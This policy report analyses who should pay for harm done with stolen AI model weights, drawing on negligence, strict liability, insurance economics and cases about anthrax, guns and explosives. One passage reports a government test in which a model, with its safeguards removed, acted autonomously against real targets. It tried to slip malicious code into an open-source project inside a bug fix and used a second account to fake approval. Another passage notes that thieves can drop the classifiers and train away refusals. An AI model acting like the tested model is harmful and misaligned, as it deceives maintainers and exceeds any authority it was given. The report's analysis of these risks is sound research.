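# Liability and Insurance for the Harm Done with Stolen AI Model Weights

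## Why the costs of weight theft fall on others, and how liability and insurance could shift them

Liability and insurance can both make the developer of an AI model pay for the harm a thief does with a stolen copy. Under liability, the people harmed sue the developer for compensation. Under insurance, the developer pays an insurer a yearly premium to cover those claims, and the premium should rise and fall with the chance of a theft. Neither requires a government to decide which locks, staff checks or network designs a developer must use. Theft by foreign states is the hardest case. State hackers can get past defences that stop ordinary criminals, and victims can seldom collect from a foreign state, which leaves the developer as the obvious party to sue. No court appears to have decided such a claim yet, so most of the evidence comes from thefts of other things and from foreign states' attacks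 on other targets.

### What a thief gets

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on large amounts of data. Training takes enormous computing power, but copying the weights takes only storage space and a network connection. Anyone who has the file and enough specialised chips can run the model and alter it.

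Stolen weights are harder to contain than stolen access to a model. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to the developer Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name. They could access one of the models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which was possible because the contractors had a key and not the weights. Once a thief holds the weights, the developer has no key to cancel. The thief can make more copies, keep one offline and pass another on, and a court order to delete them would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

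Some safeguards are also separate from the weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and keeps Mythos 5 for invited users. The two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights does not need to run the classifiers. The thief can also weaken any refusals the developer trained into the weights by training the model further.

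The same commentary describes a test that gives some idea of what a capable model can do in that condition. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and with normal safeguards removed. In ten runs a model acted on its own against real targets. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 distinct actions. In the most serious one, it tried to plant a malicious program in an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. The models had not been stolen, and the test does not predict how much damage a stolen model would do. But a thief with bad intentions would start from a similar position and would be pushing the model towards harm.

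### How well developers guard their weights

The usual yardstick is a scale that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with long ties to national security work, published in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attackers that a developer at that level can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack whatever looks easy.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
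- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- SL5: the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

The steps between security levels are large. RAND described the SL3 attacker as roughly ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and the SL5 attacker as about a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below RAND's SL3. Reuters, in an account published by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, said it could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither company is "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable'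 to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems.

The objection is fair about the exact rating, because outsiders cannot see most of the controls that matter. It does much less to weaken the claim about states, which Anthropic itself concedes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the company's current protections, along with state attackers who chain together new "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the bar of protecting against these attackers. A separate analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also places the leading companies at roughly SL3.

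Anthropic's reasons for excluding states have changed. An earlier version of its safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, on the ground that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In May 2025 Anthropic described its new security measures as protection against non-state attackers, and that same month it widened the exclusion for insiders. By August 2026, according to Faisal, it was conceding that models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 needed better protection than it was giving them.

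The company also expects model weights to become harder to protect. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists its reasons: new computing sites with uneven security keep coming online, attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive each time a developer closes off a legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities.

Developers already take steps to protect their weights. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its network and a rule that two people must approve access. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have also been recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Developers have their own reasons to guard an asset that cost them so much, but those reasons reflect only part of the harm a theft could cause.

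### External cost

Economists call harm an external cost when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Arthur Pigou, who made the idea central to *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), gave the example of sparks from railway engines setting fire to woods. A railway that does not pay for the burned trees has little reason to fit its engines with a device that catches sparks.

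A numerical example, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, shows how the same thing can happen with weights. A developer faces a 10% chance each year that a state steals its weights. Spending $300 million a year on security would cut that chance to 4%. A theft costs the developer $1 billion in lost business and secrets, and costs outsiders $20 billion.

| Expected loss per year | Without the spending | With the spending | Saving |
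|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Outsiders | $2 billion | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| Everyone together | $2.1 billion | $840 million | $1.26 billion |

Spending the $300 million would save society $1.26 billion but would save the developer only $60 million. Managers who consider only the company's interest will therefore reject it, even if they calculate carefully.

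The market will not close the gap either. Customers can demand good security to protect their own data, but a foreign state could use a stolen model to attack a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer and so has no contract through which to ask for more protection.

The $300 million represents more than guards and software. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's list of what better security would take: cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. These measures could slow the development of new models. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not, which may be why Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it would like every developer to be required to do. *Anthropic Responsible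 Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), notes that RAND's SL4 is among the policy's recommendations for the industry.

The figure for outsiders' harm is by far the least certain. It counts only the harm that a thief does with the stolen model and could not have done without it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, stealing Mythos 5 adds little harm. If free models are some months behind, the extra harm is mostly what the thief does before they catch up. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of faster cyberattacks and even new pandemics if malicious actors obtain frontier models, and such harm could quickly far exceed $20 billion. Nobody has measured the extra harm, and a figure ten times higher or lower would be hard to rule out.

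### A tax, a mandate or a lawsuit

Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the external cost. In the example, the government would charge the developer $2 billion a year while the chance of theft was 10%, and $800 million once it fell to 4%. The security spending would then save the developer $1.2 billion in tax on top of the $60 million it would save anyway, so the developer would choose to spend the money without being told to. But the government would have to estimate the chance of theft and the size of the harm for each developer before any theft occurred.

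A mandate depends less on an estimate of harm, but whoever writes it must know which measures work and what they cost. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, favours a mandate. Mehta reports her saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Courts assess liability only after a theft has caused harm they can measure. Before that, the developer estimates what it might owe and chooses the precautions that reduce that amount most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that liability works well where firms know more about their risks than regulators do, but badly where a firm could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit. In the case of stolen weights, developers know their own systems and what a delay would cost them, while governments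 know more about the attackers, which is why Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments. A developer may also be unable to pay, since the harm could exceed everything it owns.

### What a claimant has to prove

The ordinary claim is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In the United States and other common-law countries, the claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

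The claimant must first show that the developer owed a duty of care to people like the claimant, who may be strangers to it. Courts are often reluctant to find such a duty when someone else's crime directly caused the harm.

Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). Where a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. In the example, B is $300 million, and cutting the chance of a $21 billion loss by six percentage points is worth $1.26 billion, so a developer that does not spend the money is negligent by a wide margin.

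A real court would have no such table, and both sides could cite the news. A developer would point out that no competitor can stop a determined state either. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the owners liable although most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The developer's better argument is that no affordable precaution would have worked. On the day of the Financial Times story, the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of breaching sensitive CIA and FBI networks, as The Jerusalem Post also relates. If intelligence agencies cannot keep such attackers out, a jury may doubt that another $300 million would have helped a software company.

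Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the developer's failure, and that no later act, such as the thief's crime, counts as a superseding cause that ends the developer's responsibility. The but-for requirement is hard to apply because, in the example, four of every ten thefts that occur without the spending would also have occurred with it, and nobody can say which four. A civil court usually asks whether the claimant's version is more likely than not, and a six in ten chance narrowly meets that standard. If the spending had reduced the chance of theft only to 6%, the same reasoning would defeat every claim, even though the spending would still have been well worth it.

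Finally, the harm must be of a kind the law compensates. Injury and property damage qualify, but lost income without either often does not.

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and damage but not that the developer breached a duty of care. The developer therefore also pays for harm from thefts that good security fails to stop, which gives it a reason to consider how many dangerous models it keeps as well as how it guards them.

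### What insurance adds

A developer that might owe $20 billion once in a decade or two may prefer to pay a yearly premium. If courts made it pay for all the harm to outsiders, an insurer that covered this liability in full would expect to pay out $2 billion a year at a 10% yearly chance of theft and $800 million at 4%. It would charge those amounts plus its own costs and profit. The developer could then weigh spending $300 million on security against a premium that is $1.2 billion lower. The insurer would in effect put a price on the expected harm, as Pigou's tax official would, but with its own money at stake if it misjudged the risk.

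This works only if the insurer can tell a well-guarded developer from a badly guarded one. If it can't, it charges both the same, and the developer gets back only the original $60 million for its $300 million. Insurance would then undo what liability achieved. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once somebody else bears the loss. To avoid it, an insurer would have to see far more than the public does. For instance, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls in the public version of its August report.

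Some risks are hard to insure at any price. Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out the usual criteria, and the ones that bear most on stolen weights are these:

- Losses should come at random, and not because the insured party brought them about.
- They should be frequent enough, across enough separate customers, for an insurer to estimate their probability and average size.
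- The largest possible loss should be one that the insurer can survive.
- The insurer should know roughly as much about the risk as the customer does.
- The premium should be high enough to cover the risk and low enough for customers to pay.

House fires meet all of these conditions reasonably well, but weight theft meets few of them. The handful of frontier developers share some of the same cloud providers and software, so one flaw could expose several at once. Insurers have no record of past claims from which to calculate a rate. Even a good record would be a poor guide to the following year, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to the defences they find.

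### How much of the harm a developer must expect to pay

So far the example has assumed either that outsiders recover nothing or that they recover everything. Reality will lie between the two. Let the recovery fraction, r, be the share of the harm to outsiders that the developer can expect to pay for, after every obstacle to recovery. A theft then costs the developer its own $1 billion plus r times $20 billion. In billions of dollars, the security spending pays for itself if

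0.06 × (1 + 20r) ≥ 0.3

Dividing both sides by 0.06 gives 1 + 20r ≥ 5, so r must be at least 20%. At that point the developer expects to pay $4 billion after a theft. Liability can therefore change this decision even when it is far from complete.

The threshold depends heavily on the invented figures. If the harm to outsiders were $100 billion, the developer would need to expect to pay only 4% of it. If instead the spending cut the chance of theft only from 10% to 8%, the developer would need to expect to pay 70% of the harm. A further step towards the top of RAND's scale would be harder to induce than the first. If another $300 million a year cut the chance of theft from 4% to 1%, society would still gain, but r would have to reach 45%.

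The threshold also depends on the legal rule. It is 20% under strict liability, and under negligence if the developer pays only for thefts that the spending would have prevented. It drops to 12% if a developer that spends the money is safe from every claim and one that does not is liable for every theft, because spending then removes the whole expected liability. But the developer would have to know in advance what a court will accept as reasonable care against a state, and at present it has little guidance, so 20% is the safer figure.

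The effects of the obstacles to recovery multiply, so r can fall quickly. If victims have an even chance of proving that the stolen model did the damage, courts hold the developer responsible despite the thief's crime half the time, and the law compensates half of the losses, r is only 12.5%. Each of those assumptions is fairly generous. If the developer went bankrupt, or an insurer refused to pay because a state was behind the attack, victims would receive even less. The cases about stolen anthrax, guns and explosives, terrorist attacks and state hacking help to show how large such reductions are in practice.

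## Stolen anthrax and stolen guns: when an owner answers for a thief's crimes

A developer sued over stolen weights would argue that the thief did the harm. American owners of other dangerous things have raised the same defence for decades, with mixed results. The case closest to weight theft in the scale of the danger involved anthrax, a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them. The owners in that case lost the argument over whether they owed a duty of care. Gun owners have often done better, mostly because courts thought too much had happened between the theft and the shooting.

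### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to media companies and two US senators. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, inhaled spores and died on 5 October. Four more people died and 17 fell ill, according to CBS News' *U.S. to pay widow $2.5M in 2001 anthrax death*.

His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the US government, which ran the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation, as possible sources of the spores. She alleged that the Army laboratory had been losing samples since 1992 and had still not secured its stocks. She also alleged that Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of staff with access to anthrax or monitored them properly. Nobody yet knew who had sent the letters, so she could not say in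 her complaint how the sender had obtained the spores.

Both defendants replied that they owed no duty to a stranger and had no power to control an unknown criminal. The federal trial judge let the claims proceed. The federal appeals court found no Florida precedent that settled the point, so it sent the Supreme Court of Florida a certified question asking whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous" materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent outsiders from getting hold of them and spreading them. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida court answered yes, by four votes to one.

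Florida courts find a duty wherever someone's conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" for others, and they demand more care as the risk grows. The defendants' best reply was that they had only failed to act, and the law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger. The majority held that keeping and testing anthrax was an act, and that doing it with poor security was careless. The judges borrowed a comparison from a standard textbook, in which an engine driver who fails to blow the whistle is driving the train badly rather than declining to help the people on the track. They also stressed that potential victims can do almost nothing to protect themselves once the spores are loose.

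Most of this also applies to a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps the weights on its servers. The developer chose the activity that creates the risk, and the people at risk have no say in how it guards the weights.

In dissent, Justice Wells thought the court should have applied strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, which courts have also applied to explosives. But he read that rule as protecting only people whom the laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed. In his view, that did not include the general public, so he would have answered no. His limit would hurt claimants badly in a case about weights, because almost anyone with a computer could be a victim of a stolen model.

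Establishing a duty only allows a claim to proceed, as the majority pointed out in the Eleventh Circuit's *Stevens v. Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009). The case went back to the trial court, where Maureen Stevens still had to prove carelessness and causation. By then the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick who killed himself in 2008, had sent the letters. Genetic tests tied the spores to a flask in his keeping. This helped greatly to show where the anthrax came from, but not who took it, since as many as 219 people had access to spores from the flask, according to PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*. ProPublica reported that the government's own lawyers then told the court that Ivins had no access in his secure laboratory to the equipment needed to make the powder. This seemed to undercut the FBI's conclusion, but the lawyers corrected the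 statement four days later.

The government raised two further defences in 2011. Its *Defendant United States' Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011) relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence but preserves the government's immunity from claims that arise from assault or battery. In a separate filing, the government argued that its conduct was not the legal cause of the death, and pointed out that Stevens was the first person in US history to be maliciously killed with a pathogen. The first developer sued over stolen weights could likewise argue that the crime was unprecedented.

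No court ruled on that argument. The parties settled in late 2011, shortly before the judge was due to decide whether to dismiss the suit or send it to trial. The family had asked for $50 million. The government paid $2.5 million and admitted no fault.

CBS News reported that other victims' suits had been dismissed by then, though at least one was on appeal. Even if the payment covered everything the Stevens family had lost, the government had paid for only one of the five deaths, ten years afterwards. An AI developer would probably be somewhat more likely to have to pay, because some of the obstacles to these suits protect only the government. Maureen Stevens gave up her strict liability claim against the United States because the Act does not allow one, and a judge held that the Postal Service was immune from a suit by workers at a contaminated mail facility.

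### When a crime ends the owner's responsibility

The usual starting point for American judges is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It is not binding, but courts often adopt its rules. Three sections of the second edition, published in 1965, deal with other people's crimes:

- Section 302B: conduct may be negligent if the person should realise that it creates an unreasonable risk of harm through somebody else's crime.
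- Section 448: a deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The exception is where the defendant should have realised that the opportunity might arise and that someone might take it.
- Section 449: if the likelihood of the crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct negligent, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability.

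Section 302B is about whether the defendant was careless, while the other two are about whether a careless defendant still has to pay once a criminal has intervened.

If a pharmacy leaves its opioid cabinet unlocked overnight and a burglar steals the drugs, the theft does not excuse the pharmacy under section 449. Leaving the cabinet unlocked is careless only because someone might steal the drugs. If the theft were an excuse, the duty to lock the cabinet would mean nothing, because the pharmacy would be excused whenever its breach led to harm. The pharmacy has a much better defence if the burglar drops a cigarette and burns down the shop next door, because fire is not the reason for locking up opioids.

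Weight security is also meant to stop theft, and it matters to outsiders because a thief might use the copy to harm them. Under section 449, then, neither the theft nor a later attack of a kind the developer had reason to expect would free the developer from liability. The Supreme Court of California approved an earlier version of the section in the 1940s, which could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are based in San Francisco.

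The Restatement's third edition uses a more general test. Under section 34, when someone else's act also contributes to the harm, a careless defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. A crime by a third party does not automatically rule out liability, but a court may consider how unforeseeable, unusual or blameworthy it was. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a similar modern trend, in which a third party's misuse blocks a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They expect warnings from AI experts and the companies' own statements to help claimants show that misuse was foreseeable. They also warn that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

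Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that the third edition goes too far. They complain that it denies the problem exists by treating a person who gives a wrongdoer the opportunity to do harm just like a person who carelessly injures someone directly. A judge who agreed would presumably require more than ordinary carelessness before making a developer pay for a spy's crime.

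### Three stolen guns

If section 449 settled everything, people who leave guns within a thief's reach would regularly lose in court. Often they don't.

The Montana Supreme Court's *Estate of Strever v. Cline* (1996) concerned a pistol stolen from a pickup parked overnight on a street in Billings. The pickup's owner, Thomas Susanj, had left the pistol and ammunition in a bag under the seat, with a camera, binoculars and other attractive goods in the cab. Nobody found signs of forced entry. Three boys took several items, then came back with a fourth, who found the gun. Steven Cline, who was 14 and high on marijuana, waved it about with his finger on the trigger. The gun fired as he tried to remove the ammunition clip, killing 11-year-old Robert Strever, who had taken part in the thefts.

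The court held that a gun owner owes the whole public a duty to store the weapon safely, partly because locking a truck is a small burden and liability insurance for the risk was readily available at a reasonable price. It also refused to let someone else's crime automatically excuse the owner, and overruled three of its earlier decisions on that point. Susanj still won, because two thefts and one grossly negligent act had come between his carelessness and the death, and the court thought no reasonable person could call that series of events foreseeable.

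The two halves of the opinion are hard to reconcile. The majority defended the duty by writing that it takes no special insight to see that a thief might take a gun from an unlocked truck full of valuables. But a teenager handling a stolen gun recklessly is hardly more surprising than the theft itself.

The claimant got further in *Jupin v. Kask*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 2006. Sharon Kask owned a house where her boyfriend kept about thirty guns in a homemade cabinet in the basement. The cabinet was padlocked, but anyone could remove the padlock's fitting by undoing a few exposed screws. The boyfriend's adult son, Jason Rivers, had a key to the house and came and went when nobody was home. Kask knew he had been arrested for two assaults and had spent time under psychiatric observation. Rivers undid the screws, took a revolver and put the screws back. When the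 police stopped him in May 1999, he ran, and during the chase he shot Officer Lawrence Jupin three times, fatally wounding him.

The trial judge had ruled for Kask, but the higher court reversed the ruling on negligence and left a jury to decide whether the locked cabinet had been good enough. Kask's testimony hurt her case, because she had agreed under questioning that a stolen gun was dangerous in the wrong hands and that people who store guns should guard against theft. The court called the risk "both foreseeable and foreseen".

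But Kask had in effect let the thief into the house. The court expressly left open whether an owner would be liable if a stranger broke in, and cited a survey by the law professor Andrew McClurg, who found that owners won more of those cases than they lost. In a 2011 case about a stolen handgun, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire distinguished the Massachusetts decision because Kask had in effect given the thief access. It noted that the claimant had found no case in which a court had upheld a negligence claim against a gun owner in circumstances like hers.

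The chain of events was longest in the Ninth Circuit's *James Steinle v. United States* (2021). John Woychowski, a federal ranger travelling with his family, parked on the San Francisco waterfront on the evening of 27 June 2015. He left a loaded pistol in a backpack in the car, without the trigger lock his agency had issued. The court counted six events between that and the death of Kathryn Steinle on 1 July:

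1. Someone broke into the locked car.
2. Someone took a backpack that looked harmless.
3. Someone found the pistol inside it.
4. Someone took the pistol out of its holster, wrapped it in cloth and left or lost it half a mile away.
5. Juan Francisco Lopez-Sanchez picked up the bundle near a bench on a pier, four days after the theft, and fired the gun, apparently without aiming.
6. The bullet bounced off the ground and hit Steinle, who was walking with her father.

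Nobody learned who stole the pistol or how many people had held it. The trial judge had relied on the "separation in time, space, actors, and conduct", Courthouse News reported. The appeals court agreed that the link was too remote for any jury to consider, so it did not decide whether Woychowski owed Steinle a duty. It cited for comparison a 2018 decision in which a California court held that Apple was not the legal cause of a crash, although its phones lacked a feature that would have stopped the driver from making video calls at motorway speed.

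Liability depends heavily on how generally a judge describes what happened. Steinle's death can be described as a shooting with a gun stolen from a parked car, which is what a trigger lock is meant to prevent. It can also be described as a ricochet after a stranger picked up a bundle on a pier, which sounds like a freak accident. The Massachusetts judges required only that the same general kind of harm be foreseeable, whereas the Ninth Circuit examined each link in the chain of events. If model weights were stolen, the victims' lawyers would want a short, general description, while the AI developer's lawyers would want to list in detail everything a foreign intelligence service did between copying the file and causing the damage.

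### Statutes that change the result

Legislatures can override these decisions in either direction. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Property owner's immunity from damage caused by use of property unlawfully taken* (1997), in force a year after the Billings decision, the owner of stolen personal property is not liable for injuries that arise from its use while someone else has it, unless the owner was grossly negligent. The section is not limited to guns, so a developer sued in Montana would surely try to rely on it. The victims would answer that copied weights never left the developer's possession.

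Oregon took the opposite approach in 2021. Its storage law requires people to secure a gun with a lock, in a locked container or in a locked gun room whenever it is out of their control. If someone obtains an unsecured gun and injures a person with it within two years, the breach counts as negligence in itself, with some exceptions. The victim does not have to argue about what a reasonable owner would have done, and the two-year period makes it harder to argue that a four-day gap is too long. Owners must also report a theft within 72 hours.

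Since 2005, federal law has rewarded handgun owners who use a locking device with immunity from most suits over what a thief does with the gun. Congress gave gun manufacturers and dealers much broader protection in the same year. The US Supreme Court relied on that protection in June 2025 when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson over guns that traffickers had supplied to drug cartels.

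A combination of the Oregon and federal rules would suit weight theft fairly well. In the running example, it would lower the recovery fraction needed to justify the security spending from 20% to 12%. A trigger lock is simple to describe and costs a few dollars, but writing the equivalent rule for weights would require a legislature to specify what counts as adequate security against a state attacker. Much of the appeal of liability was that nobody in government would need to do that.

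### An insider and an interception

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies this law directly to stolen weights. In one of his hypothetical cases, a developer protects a model poorly against theft by its own staff, and an employee steals it and uses one of its dangerous capabilities to kill many people. In another, a developer sends a model to a government body for classified safety testing without taking reasonable precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepts it and uses it to kill many people.

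The second case is plausible. Ramakrishnan cites a report that OpenAI staff, with armed security, carried one model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

He argues that victims could sue for negligence in both cases. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, including by enabling a criminal to cause it. Courts sometimes make an exception for criminal misuse on grounds of policy or fairness. But he says they often decline to do so when the criminal stole a dangerous thing from the defendant, at least if the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. He cites the Florida anthrax decision and section 449.

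Products liability, which makes sellers liable for defective goods, would not help the victims. Some of its rules are stricter than negligence, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but it covers only those who sell or otherwise distribute a product. A developer whose weights are stolen has not distributed them, even if customers pay to use the same model online. Judges could extend products liability to the storage of weights, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would have awkward side effects, since products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built a small application on a freely released model could become liable for the model's defects.

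He is probably right about products liability, which depends on a definition, but the anthrax decision doesn't give his view of negligence enough support. The court decided only that a duty existed, on allegations it had to assume were true, and the case settled before any ruling on causation. Both of his cases also have very short causal chains, because whoever takes the model also does the killing. The pistol on the pier looks like a closer comparison if a foreign agency instead passes a copy to a contractor, who leaks it to a criminal group that attacks a hospital two years later.

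Ramakrishnan is more persuasive on a different obstacle, the requirement of but-for causation. On a strict reading, it defeats every claim if good security would have stopped fewer than half of thefts. He points out that judges often relax this requirement when the defendant was plainly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happened, a jury may find that the act caused it. This reasoning resembles that of section 449, and it would help victims most where the attacker was strong enough to have had a good chance of defeating even good security.

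Clear evidence of carelessness therefore helps a claimant in two ways, and much of it would come from the developer. Anthropic's published admission that its protections do not cover the most capable state attackers could help in much the same way as Kask's testimony did. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate its risks, or at least not to write them down.

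### Whether weights are more like anthrax or guns

In the severity of the harm they could cause, stolen weights are closer to anthrax than to guns, at least for the most capable models. The Florida judges wrote of a "virtually unparalleled risk" to the public, and a developer that restricts a model to invited users because of what it could do has partly conceded that the risk is severe. The comparison is weaker for a model barely better than one anyone can download, since the thief gains little by stealing it. Severity also affects the outcome less than one might expect. The Montana court called for a very high degree of care with guns but still found for the owner, because the chain of events leading to the harm was too long, however dangerous the gun.

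Model weights are also more like anthrax than guns in having few lawful holders. Montana's chief justice, who disagreed with his colleagues about the duty, worried that ordinary citizens who keep guns for hunting or protection might be sued after a burglary. A duty on a handful of frontier developers raises no such worry. But several cloud companies and outside testers may also hold a developer's weights, and hundreds of its employees may have access to them. Each additional holder gives the developer someone else to blame. PBS's *Judge Allows Feds to Revise Filing in Anthrax Case* reports that the government first suggested that live spores from Ivins's flask had gone to more laboratories than the FBI had said, then withdrew the statement.

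Claims over stolen weights may be weakest on the time between theft and harm. The length of the gap does not decide these cases by itself, since Strever died within hours of the first theft and the claim still failed. In the San Francisco case, the problem was that nobody could account for the four days in between. A state that steals a model will try to hide what it does with it, and might use the copy quietly for years. Delay also reduces the harm attributable to the theft, since freely available models may catch up in the meantime. But a developer that learns of a theft early has time to warn people. If it kept quiet, it would lack the defense available in the New Hampshire case, where the court could set aside part of the claim because the owner had not discovered the theft until after the murder.

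A thief would probably also modify the model, most obviously by training away its refusals. This should not excuse the developer. Whoever sent the anthrax letters probably had to grow and dry the spores first, and the Stevens family's lawyers argued that a tiny stolen sample would have been enough to start from. Removing refusals is cheap and well known, and the risk that a thief will do it is one of the main reasons to guard the weights. The case against the developer weakens as the thief does more of the work. If a state spends a year and a lot of computing power on further training, a judge could reasonably attribute the dangerous abilities to the state.

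A developer would probably be more exposed to claims over what the thief does soon after the theft than over what later holders do. Suppose each accounts for $10 billion of the $20 billion in harm to outsiders in the running example. If courts held the developer responsible for the first kind of harm four times in five, and never for the second, it would expect to pay $8 billion, a recovery fraction of 40%. That is twice the 20% needed to justify the security spending. But this assumes that victims can prove the stolen model did the damage and that the law compensates all of their losses. If each assumption holds only half the time, the recovery fraction drops to 10%, too low for the developer to justify spending the $300 million.

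## Stolen explosives: strict liability when no precaution is enough

The claims over stolen anthrax and stolen guns depended on showing that the owner had been careless. A state could steal the weights from even a careful developer, and the victims would then need strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. American courts have long applied strict liability to explosives, and in one Alaskan case those storing the explosives had to pay even though thieves had caused the explosion.

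### When no reasonable precaution would have worked

In the running example, spending $300 million a year on security cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%. Suppose instead that the thief is a state agency that gives the job top priority, so the same spending cuts the chance only to 9.9%. Under Judge Hand's test, the spending is worth 0.1% of $21 billion, or $21 million a year, far less than it costs. A developer that doesn't spend the money is therefore not careless, so the victims cannot prove breach.

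Victims also cannot prove but-for causation, because 99 of every 100 thefts would have happened anyway. This can defeat a claim even where the developer was plainly careless. If the developer left a known flaw unrepaired for a year but the agency had three other ways in, repairing the flaw would not have kept the agency out. The looser approach to causation in *Zuchowicz* might rescue that claim, since the developer did something wrong, but it would not help victims who cannot show a breach.

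Anthropic's admission that no frontier developer is protected against the most capable state attackers could help both the company and the victims in a negligence suit. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the company could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals' security was no better, but the victims would still have to identify an affordable precaution that would have prevented the theft.

Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove. The victims have to show that the harm resulted from the developer keeping the weights, but not that better security would have prevented it.

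### The Anchorage explosion

On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine in the suburbs north of Anchorage. The blast damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away, and an earthquake station 30 miles away recorded it. Four young men had broken in, set a charge and fled. They had apparently stolen explosives from the site a day or two earlier and wanted to hide the theft.

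The chemical company du Pont leased the magazine from the federal government, and a firm called Yukon Equipment ran it. When the owners of damaged property sued, the companies could point out that the magazine stood on 1,870 acres the government had set aside for explosives, was more than 3,800 feet from the nearest building used for anything else, and apparently complied with federal rules. But the companies also knew that thieves had broken into their magazines at least six times before.

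In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), Justice Matthews held for the Supreme Court of Alaska that anyone who stores explosives is liable for the blast damage regardless of fault, so the court did not have to decide whether the companies had been careless. He followed *Exner v. Sherman Power* (1931), in which a federal appeals court had said that whoever keeps dynamite where it endangers others does so "at his peril". The companies had created the risk to benefit their own business, and the neighbours' only connection with that business was the damage, so the loss was a cost of storing explosives. Matthews added that the rule would still encourage companies to choose safe sites, because an explosion in a remote place leaves them less damage to pay for.

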